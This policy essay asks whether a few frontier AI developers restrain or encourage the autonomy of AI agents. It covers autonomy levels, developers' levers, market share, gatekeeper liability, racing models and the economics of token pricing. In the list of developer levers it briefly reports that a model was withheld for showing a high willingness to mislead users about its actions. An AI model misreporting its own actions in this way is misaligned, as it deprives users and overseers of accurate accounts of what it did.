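# Do frontier AI developers promote or restrain agent autonomy?

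## How much say do a few companies have over what AI agents may do on their own?

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages, filling in web forms and buying things. A model without tools only takes in and produces text or images. The rest of an agent is ordinary software, called the scaffold, which gives the model its tools, keeps a memory of the job so far and runs the model in a loop. The model proposes an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the job ends or somebody stops it. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper et al., 2025), a catalogue of 67 agents already in use, similarly describes these systems as a general-purpose model plus scaffolding for reasoning, planning, memory and tool use.

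An agent's model and scaffold can come from different companies. Any competent programmer can write a simple scaffold, but training a model at or near the highest general capability of the day takes data centres, chips and billions of dollars. Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, do it. The main American ones are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (Grok). Most agents run on a model that somebody else trained, so these firms could in principle limit what agents do without a person's approval.

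### Autonomy and capability

An agent's autonomy is how much it does between one human decision and the next, while its capability is what it could do if nobody stopped it. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, agents that keep working on their own cloud computers after the user has left. In an OpenAI example retold in Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The tester's Dot found the gap, drew up an invoice, asked for approval and sent the invoice once it was approved. Without the approval step, the Dot would have the same capability, since it could already send the invoice, but more autonomy.

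*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a framework that treats autonomy as a design decision, which a developer can make either way with the same model, tools and surroundings. It distinguishes autonomy from agency, an agent's capacity to carry out intended actions, which depends on its tools. An agent that runs all day unsupervised with only a calculator has high autonomy but hardly any agency. OpenAI has used the same distinction in Dots. When a Dot does research unprompted, its connections are read-only, so it can look through the user's apps but cannot send a message or change anything in them.

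In practice, capability and autonomy are harder to separate. Customers won't leave an agent alone for an afternoon with a job it usually fails, so its capability limits how much autonomy they will want. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that capability influences autonomy. In the test they propose, a tester runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adds more human involvement in each round until the agent passes. The amount of help it needed sets its autonomy level. But an agent can fail the unaided round either because its maker built it to wait for an answer or because it isn't capable enough, and the result doesn't distinguish the two.

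The levels themselves go by what the user still has to do.

1. The user is the operator. The user plans and does the work, and the agent helps when called. Feng and colleagues put Microsoft Copilot here.
2. The user is a collaborator. Both plan, both work, and the user can edit the agent's output or take over at any moment. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fits when a programmer works alongside it in the same files.
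3. The user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the job and comes back for preferences and expertise. The user can ask for changes but can no longer step in directly. Feng and colleagues' example is Gemini Deep Research, a Google product that researches a question and writes a report.
4. The user is an approver. The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. Dots belong here, since they come with built-in rules for when to act and when to ask, and users can add their own.
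5. The user is an observer, with an activity log and an off switch. Feng and colleagues name only research systems at this level, among them The AI Scientist, which runs machine-learning research from idea to finished paper.

Feng and colleagues drew up their examples in June 2025 and did not rate Claude Code or Dots. Someone else could reasonably place either of those a step higher or lower, because the level depends more on how a product is set up than on the product itself. A Dot's owner can sort actions into those it takes independently, those that need approval and those it may never take, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). An owner who lets it do nearly everything independently has moved it most of the way to level 5 without any change by OpenAI. Feng and colleagues also caution against making much of the gap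 between levels 4 and 5, arguing that an agent that needs only one click of approval to earn money poses much the same risk as an agent that needs none.

### What a frontier developer can do about it

A frontier developer can move agents up or down this scale in at least six ways.

- Training. Practice on long tasks lets a model go further before it gets stuck and needs a person. The venture firm Sequoia Capital, which interviewed the OpenAI team behind the 2025 product ChatGPT agent, describes a model that learned to use its tools by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score) on thousands of virtual machines and can work for hours.
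- Release. Holding a model back keeps every agent that would have run on it at the old model's limits. OpenAI did this the day before it launched Dots. It shelved a stronger version of the model behind them, which it said had shown a high willingness to mislead users about its actions, as reported in Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*.
- Access terms. The contract settles who may build on a model and for what, so a developer can forbid unsupervised uses or cut a customer off.
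- Defaults. The settings that a product ships with fix the points at which the agent stops to ask. A Dot needs explicit consent to change a password or permanently delete data, and customers on OpenAI's Enterprise plan get no Dots until an administrator switches them on.
- Price. An agent calls its model at every step, so the price of a call limits how long a job is worth leaving to it. OpenAI lets users talk to a Dot for free but counts the work it does against their usage limits.
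- Monitoring. A developer that watches its agents run can stop one halfway, and may allow more at the outset for that reason. OpenAI's safeguards pause or stop a Dot on detecting malicious instructions or behaviour, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching*.

Developers have already used access terms to shut customers out, though for commercial reasons. *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), a Brookings commentary, lists three cases. Anthropic cut off the coding startup Windsurf in April 2025, when OpenAI was about to buy it, then OpenAI itself that August, then xAI in January 2026. Each case involved a competitor, and none was about how much an agent did without supervision. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models to build a competing product, and Google and OpenAI have narrower bans on developing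 competing models. These cases show that developers can refuse access, but they are poor evidence that any developer would do so to keep agents under control.

This power can also be blunt. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was ordered to block foreign nationals from its top models. Jan Karstens, technology chief at the software company Avantra, recalls in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) that the only way to comply in time was to switch the models off for everyone. In a poll of 500 US executives by the automation company Zapier, also cited by ITPro, 47% of enterprises said they would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day. A company would be reluctant to cause that much disruption to stop one badly behaved agent.

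### How few companies are there?

The most quoted estimate, from Menlo Ventures' *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025), is that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Together the three received 88%, and Meta's Llama models, Cohere, Mistral and many others shared the rest. Menlo surveyed 495 US decision-makers in November 2025, weighted their answers by business size and checked the results against published revenue. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, as the report discloses.

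Brookings overstates the estimate by describing it as control of almost 90% of a $37 billion market. The $37 billion is Menlo's total for all business spending on generative AI, more than half of it on finished applications. Spending on model access was $12.5 billion, so the three companies' share is about $11 billion.

Menlo's stake is a reason to be wary of its ranking. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by another venture firm, a16z, put OpenAI first with about 56% of business spending and found Anthropic and Google gaining on it. The two surveys disagree about which company leads, but both found that a few firms take most of the money.

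A newer figure comes from payment records rather than anyone's memory of a budget. Ramp sells payment cards to businesses and tracks what its customers buy. Its index covers more than 85,000 US businesses, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). In October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. These are shares of firms, not of spending. The headline numbers also leave out Google, and Ramp's customers are not the whole economy. But unlike Menlo's survey, the figures show that many firms pay more than one supplier. Only 56.8% of the businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6%, or half of the paying firms, must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Those firms already have a second supplier if the first refuses them something.

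The business figures don't cover consumers. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users. Meta barely appears in the business figures, but its Muse agent drew millions of downloads in September 2026, according to Business Standard.

The most direct evidence comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini. To qualify, an agent needed heavy public interest or a developer that was either worth at least $1 billion or already prominent in AI, so smaller agents may well look different. Among the agents that most people encounter, though, the model is a chokepoint, a stage of supply that most agents must pass through and few companies control. Those companies are gatekeepers that can refuse or limit what passes through it.

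### Where the control runs out

Frontier developers have the least control over agents that run in scaffolds written by other companies. Startups took 63% of AI application revenue in 2025, by Menlo's count, and many of their applications, such as the code editor Cursor, run a frontier developer's model inside the startup's own scaffold. In these applications, the model developer's defaults do not apply, and the startup's code determines whether the agent asks before deleting a file.

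The developer also sees little of what an agent does. It receives requests and returns outputs, but the software that links them into a task runs on someone else's machines. Privacy demands further limit what the developer can see. Businesses want certainty that AI companies do not keep their data, and OpenAI responded alongside the Dots launch with tools that look for safety risks without retaining business customers' data. Resellers also stand between the developer and some customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and they bill the customer themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Outsiders can't fill the gap from published documents, either. Staufer and colleagues looked for safety information on the 30 agents they studied and found nothing public in 135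 of 240 fields.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it outside its developer's control. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that these models trail closed ones by only about four months in performance, according to *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April, yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. On that platform at least, the leading companies' share of spending therefore overstates their share of activity. Traffic doesn't measure autonomy, though, since a cheap model can handle vast numbers of trivial requests. Still, if the leading companies refused to let agents do something, that limit would probably hold for months rather than years, unless the makers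 of open-weight models also refused.

Competition especially weakens a company's ability to limit agent autonomy through pricing. In Kharazian's data, the average price of the text that models process fell 21% in a month. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. A company that kept prices high to discourage long unattended runs would mostly just lose customers.

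The same problem applies to caution of any kind. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that its safety precautions might let less cautious rivals improve their models faster, as Yeni Şafak reports. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the document to mean that the company will not slow down alone. A few gatekeepers will restrain agents only if they want to, and probably only if they want to at the same time. Developers can also use the same controls to promote autonomy, by training for longer tasks, releasing sooner, loosening the defaults and cutting prices.

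## Why would a few gatekeepers restrain agents, and what must be true for that to work?

There is a reasonable case for expecting a concentrated industry to be a careful one. It goes like this.

1. Most widely used agents run on models from a handful of developers, so a limit on those models is a limit on most agents.
2. A handful of companies is easy to watch. An inspector can get to know five firms, but not five thousand.
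3. A handful is easy to regulate too, since a rule for one model reaches every product that runs on it.
4. A handful can coordinate. Five chief executives can settle on a common limit and keep an eye on one another.
5. They race each other less than a crowd would, so each feels less pressure to loosen its limits before a rival does.
6. Therefore agents will get less autonomy, and get it later, than they would if many companies built frontier models.

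The steps of the argument cover only what developers could do, or what a government could make them do. The conclusion that developers will restrain agents follows only if they gain from restraint, which they might if careful products sell better or if carelessness costs them something, such as damages or a fine. The argument omits this premise, and without it the same facts fit the opposite outcome, because five companies that can agree on a limit can also agree to lobby against one.

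The claim about regulation has support outside AI, where governments already make large firms police the companies they deal with. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo (2020) describes how the large firm writes a right of inspection into its contracts and must then pressure or punish anyone it catches breaking the rules. He thinks this is a promising tool for regulators with few resources, but warns that a badly designed version gives the large firm unaccountable power. A frontier developer could use the same kind of contract to inspect how a startup's scaffold handles approvals.

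Antitrust law complicates coordination between developers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists ways developers could cooperate, including testing each other's models, sharing reports of safety incidents and agreeing to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, and Felstead argues that the mere possibility of a case may deter developers from cooperating. In 2024 Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows.

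*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that a few companies would race less. It argues that frontier companies have an incentive to under-evaluate and under-report risks so that they can release models sooner, because each expects the maker of the most capable general model to take most of the market. Most of the researchers work at Martian, a company that routes requests among many models and would gain from a less concentrated industry. The paper also reasons mainly from incentives and does not measure how much under-reporting goes on. But the mechanism is plausible, and companies may race hardest when they expect only one or two of them to survive.

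Amazon shows what can happen when a gatekeeper profits from what it lets through. It decides who may sell on its marketplace and collected $80.44 billion in fees from outside sellers in 2020, according to Martin (2021), in *A Gatekeeper Approach to Product Liability for Amazon*. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 4,000 items there that federal agencies had declared unsafe, regulators had banned or sellers had deceptively labeled. Amazon removed some, but many were back within two weeks. It seldom paid when products injured someone, because courts mostly accepted its argument that it is not the seller since it never owns the goods. Martin proposes making a marketplace liable if it controls who sells there and profits directly from the sale. The argument for relying on a few gatekeepers would have to treat their own interests as a reason to trust them, while Martin treats the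 profit as a reason to hold them liable.

### Kraakman's conditions

*A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) traces the term gatekeeping to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who introduced it in 1947 for the wife or mother who decided which foods reached the dinner table. The narrower legal sense comes from *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986), where it means private parties who can stop someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate, such as the accountants and lawyers of a company committing fraud. A fraud on investors may need an auditor's signature, and an auditor who must pay damages for signing false accounts has a reason to refuse. Kraakman set four conditions for imposing this kind of liability, which *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes in full.

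The gatekeeper framework applies only to serious misconduct that practicable penalties on the wrongdoer can't deter. Some misuse of agents fits. Someone who runs a scam through agents on rented servers may be as hard to find as the vendor who sold Heather Oberdorf a dog collar on Amazon. The collar snapped and cost her the sight of one eye, and neither she nor Amazon could find the vendor afterwards. But a lot of the harm that agents could do involves no hidden wrongdoer. If a business owner gives a careless instruction and the agent deletes a supplier's records, the supplier knows whom to sue. The framework also assumes that the gatekeeper is a third party, which is true of only some products. When OpenAI sells its own finished agent, as it does with Dots, it is the maker, and a court can treat it like the maker of anything else. The framework is meant for developers that supply a model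 to somebody else's scaffold, where they have the least control.

Kraakman's framework calls for a legal duty only where gatekeepers' own incentives to refuse wrongdoers are missing or inadequate, because a gatekeeper that already has good reason to turn them away does not need one. If developers meet this condition, then contrary to the argument for concentration, their small number will not produce restraint by itself, and a government would have to add the incentive.

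Laidlaw observes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. An auditor can earn the same fee for honest accounts as for false ones, and false ones put its reputation at risk. A developer that charges for usage earns more the longer an agent runs, even if the agent harms an outsider. The developer still has reasons to be careful, since customers leave a product that wrecks their files and a scandal invites regulation. Those reasons are strong when the harm falls on customers but much weaker when it falls on outsiders, who have no business to withdraw.

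The gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoer wants or what alternatives the market offers. Frontier developers meet this condition least well, because many firms already pay a second supplier and open-weight models are only months behind. Zittrain describes a similar problem with music and film piracy. The file-sharing company Grokster lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but the ruling had no practical effect on the spread of such software, because newer networks had no central service to shut down. Concentration still helps, since a customer refused by every frontier developer has to use an older or weaker model. The value of that delay depends on the harm. A few months may matter a great deal for an attack that only the newest models can carry out, but hardly at all for a scam that last year's models could run.

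For gatekeeping to work, legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who report wrongdoing to the authorities, bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones, who watch a client closely over time and influence what it does. A developer can easily act as a bouncer by closing accounts. To catch an agent partway through a harmful job, it must act as a chaperone. OpenAI can do that for Dots, which run on its own computers, but a developer sees too little of the job when its model runs in another company's scaffold.

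Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties. Requiring every agent to get approval at every step would slow many honest users to catch a few dishonest ones.

Two early internet cases suggest that a badly designed liability rule can discourage companies from looking for harm. In 1991 a federal court treated the online service CompuServe as a passive distributor and found it not liable for an allegedly defamatory newsletter. In 1995 a New York court held a rival, Prodigy, to the stricter standard of a publisher because it had tried to screen its message boards. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might prefer to be more passive as a result. Congress overrode the decision the next year, but an AI developer could have the same reason to be passive if monitoring its agents made it liable for whatever it noticed.

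Even a gatekeeper that passes all four tests may not be worth using. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), which is about corporate wrongdoing, argues that penalties on gatekeepers make sense only if, combined with penalties on the individuals and companies responsible, they deter wrongdoing more cheaply than other arrangements would. That is hard to establish even for auditors, who have been around for a long time, and nobody has the data to establish it for AI developers yet.

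### Would fewer developers race less?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical version of the claim about racing, modeling several teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI.

- There are n teams. Each has a capability drawn at random, independently of the others, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
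- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A large μ therefore means that skill mostly decides the race, and a small μ means that skimping on safety can decide it.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and succeeds. The number e, between 0 and 1, is the enmity between teams. At 0 they don't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
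- The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of n teams cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and a win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(e × n). If μ is at least e × n, all the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n), which rises with the number of teams.

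With μ at 1 and enmity at its maximum, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears, but five teams still have a 60% chance of disaster.

More teams can sometimes be safer, though. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ of 2, the formula gives a 19% risk with two teams and 44% with five. At μ of 6, when skill matters far more, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. If every team knows everyone's capability, adding teams always increases the risk.

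Armstrong and colleagues also found that the teams are safest when no team knows anything about any team's capability, including its own. This is a difficulty for a strategy that relies on watching developers closely, because published test results show each company how close its rivals are. But the model doesn't include the sharing of safety methods or incident reports, so the finding isn't an argument against Felstead's proposals.

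One reader in a LessWrong discussion listed under *ai arms race* objected that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. That need protects buyers, since an agent that pays the wrong invoices will not sell. But it doesn't protect other people from an agent that hurts them while doing exactly what its owner wants.

The model's most important assumption for agent autonomy is that precautions only slow a team down. A team with no rivals would therefore take complete precautions. It also could not push the damage onto other people, because a disaster leaves every team with nothing. But if a company that sells agents makes them stop and ask more often, some customers will buy less, even if it is the only seller. And when an agent harms a stranger, the company may lose nothing. Armstrong and colleagues give good reason to think that a few developers will usually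 hurry less than many. Whether a developer under no pressure to hurry would limit a product that sells well is a separate question about markets.

### What a single seller would do

A monopolist sells less than competing firms would, because to sell more it must lower the price of everything it sells. Solow (1974) applied this to oil and minerals in *The Economics of Resources or the Resources of Economics*, remarking that the monopolist is the conservationist's friend. Katayama and Abe later called this idea the Hotelling–Solow paradox in *Is the monopolist the friend of the conservationist?*

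The comparison with oil is loose. Oil that a monopolist leaves in the ground can be sold later, so much of the restraint is only delay, and the amount of delay depends on how demand responds to price over time. Agent-hours don't come from a stock that can be saved for later. The simpler point that a single seller sells less at any given time than competing sellers would still applies. This sounds like good news for anyone worried about harm to outsiders.

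Suppose, for example, that the price of an hour of agent work is 100 minus the number of hours sold. Each hour costs 20 to supply and does an average of 50 in external harm, meaning harm to people other than the buyer and seller. Most hours would hurt nobody, and a few would do a lot of damage. An hour is worth having only if its buyer values it at 70 or more, the cost and the harm together. The buyer of the thirtieth hour values it at exactly 70, so the best quantity for society is 30.

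Now suppose n identical firms each choose how many hours to sell, taking the others' sales as given. Each firm adds hours until the price of one more, minus what it loses by lowering the price on its existing sales, equals its cost per hour. Total sales are then n/(n + 1) × (100 − cost). The cost is 20, plus whatever share of the 50 in harm the firms bear through damages, fines or lost business. The table shows the results. Net value to society is what the hours are worth to buyers, minus the cost of supplying them and all the harm they do.

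| Sellers | Share of harm they bear | Hours sold | Price | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | 40 | 60 | 400 |
| Three | None | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Very many | None | 80 | 20 | −800 |
| One | 40% | 30 | 70 | 450 |
| Three | 40% | 45 | 55 | 338 |
| Very many | 40% | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| One | 100% | 15 | 85 | 338 |
| Three | 100% | 22.5 | 77.5 | 422 |
| Very many | 100% | 30 | 70 | 450 |

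When nobody pays for the harm, concentration helps a great deal. A single seller gets within 10 hours of the best quantity, while many competing sellers overshoot it by 50. But the single seller sells 40 hours because that makes the most money, not because it is being careful, and it would sell 40 whatever the harm was. Society would want 70 hours if the harm were 10 an hour and none if it were 80, but it would get 40 either way. Concentration restrains agents here only by raising the price, which keeps out harmless uses along with harmful ones.

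The other factor is the share of harm that sellers bear. Raising it from zero to 40% cuts the hours from 40 to 30 with a single seller, and from 60 to 45 with three. The share needed to reach 30 hours is 40% with one seller, 80% with three and close to 100% with many.

Always charging sellers for the full harm would be a mistake, as the economist James Buchanan pointed out in 1969 in *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure*. A monopolist already sells less than competitors would, and a tax equal to the harm cuts its sales further. In the example, charging a single seller for all the harm reduces its sales from 40 hours to 15 and the net value from 400 to 338, so society would have done better to leave the monopolist alone. Buchanan's point counts in favour of concentration, because a few large sellers need less correction than many small ones, though they still need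 some if the harm is large. With three sellers, which is closer to the actual market, charging for the full harm raises the net value from 0 to 422.

The example also shows why antitrust authorities would be suspicious of an agreement to hold back. Three sellers who bear none of the harm sell 20 hours each at a price of 40 and earn 400 each. Suppose they agree, for the sake of safety, to sell 10 hours each. The price rises to 70 and each earns 500. Society benefits too, but an outsider looking at the prices would see a cartel. If the sellers cared only about profit, they would agree to sell 40 hours in total and earn 533 each. The safety agreement is also fragile, because if two sellers keep to 10 hours, the third can earn 900 by selling 30, while the other two drop to 300. Felstead's case for cooperation may be sound, but the developers would have to show that they were limiting harm and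 not just sales, and somebody would have to check that they kept to the agreement.

The example's most serious limitation is that it measures autonomy by hours sold. A monopolist might sell fewer hours but let its agents act freely in all of them. High prices limit how much work people give to agents, but how often an agent stops to ask depends on its design. A monopolist might even make its agents stop to ask less often so that it could charge more per hour.

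The restraint also depends on the seller charging everyone the same price. A seller that could charge each customer the most that customer would pay would sell 80 hours, as many as a crowd of competing sellers would, because an extra sale would no longer lower the price of the others. Developers have free plans, subscriptions, usage charges and negotiated contracts, so they are somewhere between these two cases. Substitutes would also weaken the restraint. If an open-weight model could do the same work for 30 an hour, nobody would pay a monopolist 60, and total sales would be 70 hours.

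The argument assumes that every hour of agent work causes the same harm and that nobody can reduce it. But a developer can spend money on making agents safer, and much of the danger may lie in rare, very large accidents that an average doesn't show. The argument also assumes that demand doesn't depend on the number of sellers, though a large company may be better than a small one at persuading people to hand work over to agents.

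Finally, the example treats the share of harm that a developer bears as set from outside, but concentration may change it. If one bad accident put the public off agents altogether, a sole seller would lose all future sales, while each of three equal sellers would lose about a third of them. A company with most of the market therefore has more reason than a smaller one to protect the reputation of agents in general. This is the strongest reason to expect large developers to be careful voluntarily, but it applies only to accidents that the public learns of and blames on agents. For other accidents, the share depends on what courts, auditors and insurers make developers pay.

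## How do frontier developers earn money from autonomy?

Developers that sell access to a model charge by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than the average word. Output, the text a model writes, costs more than input, the text it reads. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, a chat turn with 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output costs about 3 cents. An agent run with 2 million tokens of input and 100,000 of output costs $10, about the same as 350 of those chat turns.

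Input makes up $8 of that $10 because the model keeps no memory between steps, so the scaffold sends it the whole job so far at every step. Suppose a run starts with 8,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 6,000 more, 4,000 written by the model and 2,000 returned by its tools. The model reads 152,000 tokens at the 25th step and 2 million over all 25 steps, but only 152,000 of those 2 million are new.

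Through caching, developers store text that a model has already processed and charge less when the model rereads it. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million cached tokens on Opus 5.5, a twentieth of the normal $4. The table applies OpenAI's prices to the 25-step run and to a 40-step run that grows at the same rate. The Astra prices come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

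| Model | One chat turn | 25 steps, no caching | 25 steps, cached | 40 steps, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.01 | $5.00 | $1.67 | $3.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.03 | $10.00 | $3.35 | $6.07 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.07 | $25.00 | $8.37 | $15.18 |

These figures leave out Astra's 25% surcharge for storing text, which would add 38 cents to the shorter run. Caching cuts the price of a run by two thirds, but a cached run on GPT-5.6 Sol still brings in as much revenue as 120 chat turns. The 40-step run is 60% longer than the 25-step run but costs 81% more, because each new step adds to what the model must reread. On Astra, OpenAI doubles the input price once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens, which this run would do at its 46th step if it continued. A scaffold that summarised old steps would keep the bill lower.

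Customers compare what a finished job costs, so developers compete on that cost rather than trying to make each job take as long as possible. OpenAI advertises that it trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries, and Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 does a task for about 40% less than Opus 5. If revenue per task falls by 40%, customers must assign 67% more tasks for total revenue to stay the same. So a developer mostly gains when people give agents more jobs, including longer ones that they used to do themselves.

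Waiting for people limits how much work an agent can do. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input (quoted in Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*). A session that never waited could do five times as much work in the same hours and use about five times as many tokens. That is an upper limit, since some of the waiting is surely for a person to think of the next job. Still, Anthropic has a commercial interest in features such as auto mode, in which an automated check approves most actions in the user's place.

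### Flat subscriptions

The incentive is different if the customer pays a fixed monthly fee, because each extra run adds to the seller's costs but brings in nothing extra. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives a rough idea of those costs. It reports that Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.29 billion, which is about 15 cents per dollar of sales. At the same ratio, the cached 25-step run on GPT-5.6 Sol costs the seller 49 cents. If the subscriber pays $20 a month, 41 such runs, or about two each working day, use up the whole fee.

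Serving a dollar's worth of tokens at list price may cost less than fifteen cents, because many customers get discounts. The fifteen-cent figure also leaves out lost sales. If the seller's computers are full, each subscriber's run displaces one that another customer would have bought for $3.35, and six runs displace enough sales to cancel out the subscription fee.

Sellers of flat-fee plans protect themselves by capping usage. Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud company, describes Astra as included in ChatGPT's Pro, Business and Enterprise plans at no extra charge, with a weekly or monthly limit on messages. Message limits work well for chat but badly for agents, because one message can start a run of any length. OpenAI counts a Dot's work against usage limits, which makes more sense for an always-on agent. Under a flat fee, the developer wants its agents to be useful enough to keep people subscribed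 but doesn't want them to run all night.

Anthropic earns far more from usage fees than from subscriptions. Reuters reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) that about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from customers who paid by use and $789 million from subscriptions. Anthropic expects usage fees to remain the "substantial majority" of its revenue. OpenAI has filed its prospectus only confidentially, so there is no comparable public account of what Codex (its coding agent), Dots or its other agents earn. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, many of them on free or flat-rate plans, so it probably has more reason than Anthropic to limit long agent runs.

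Google earns money from autonomy even when the agent runs on a rival's model. It and Amazon resell Claude through their cloud services, and Reuters estimates that they kept about 16 cents of each dollar of those sales in 2025. Google has also invested in Anthropic and sold it at least $114.5 billion of computing capacity through 2033. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so the tokens its Muse agent uses are a cost it has to recover some other way, much as they are under a flat subscription.

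### Selling work instead of software

Buyers can compare the price of an agent that finishes jobs by itself with a wage, whereas they compare the price of ordinary software with that of other software. Suppose a job takes an employee three hours at $70 an hour. If an agent can do it with an hour of the employee's attention, the buyer saves $140 in wages and would pay at most that for the run. If the agent needs only 10 minutes of attention, the buyer would pay up to $198. The extra autonomy is worth $58 to the buyer, several times the token bill of the run.

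Developers can't collect all of a buyer's savings while they charge by the token and rivals offer something similar. The token price is the same whether the job saves the buyer $5 or $500. But a buyer who saves $198 with a $10 agent run will look for more jobs to give to agents.

The best-documented heavy users are OpenAI's own researchers. In October 2026 the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 each, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. In mid-August those figures were about $600 and $7,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). At Anthropic's cost of 15 cents per dollar of list price, a subscriber who used as much as the median researcher did in October would cost the seller about $350 a day, far more than any ordinary subscription could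 cover.

OpenAI also reports 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, counting eight hours of continuous running as a workday. The top tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day at list price and the next four tenths at least $2,400, so the average was at least $3,260. If both figures cover the same people and days, an hour of agent work costs at least $70 at list price, about the hourly pay of someone earning $150,000 a year. But an hour of agent work isn't equivalent to an hour of human work and often produces nothing usable, and OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices. The comparison shows only that heavy agent use at list price already costs about as much as wages, and that at least one employer considers it worthwhile.

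OpenAI surveyed 101 people in its research division. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The number surveyed comes from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer's help plus a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). These choices were hypothetical, and the respondents work for the company that sells the agents, so I expect customers would give up less for them.

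Better models raise the value of leaving an agent alone. OpenAI estimates that the share of research tasks its agents finished unaided rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If a run costs $10 and fails at random, a finished task costs about $43 at a success rate of 23% and $22 at 46%. The real saving may be larger, because somebody also has to find and clear up the failures. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so some of the increase could reflect easier tasks.

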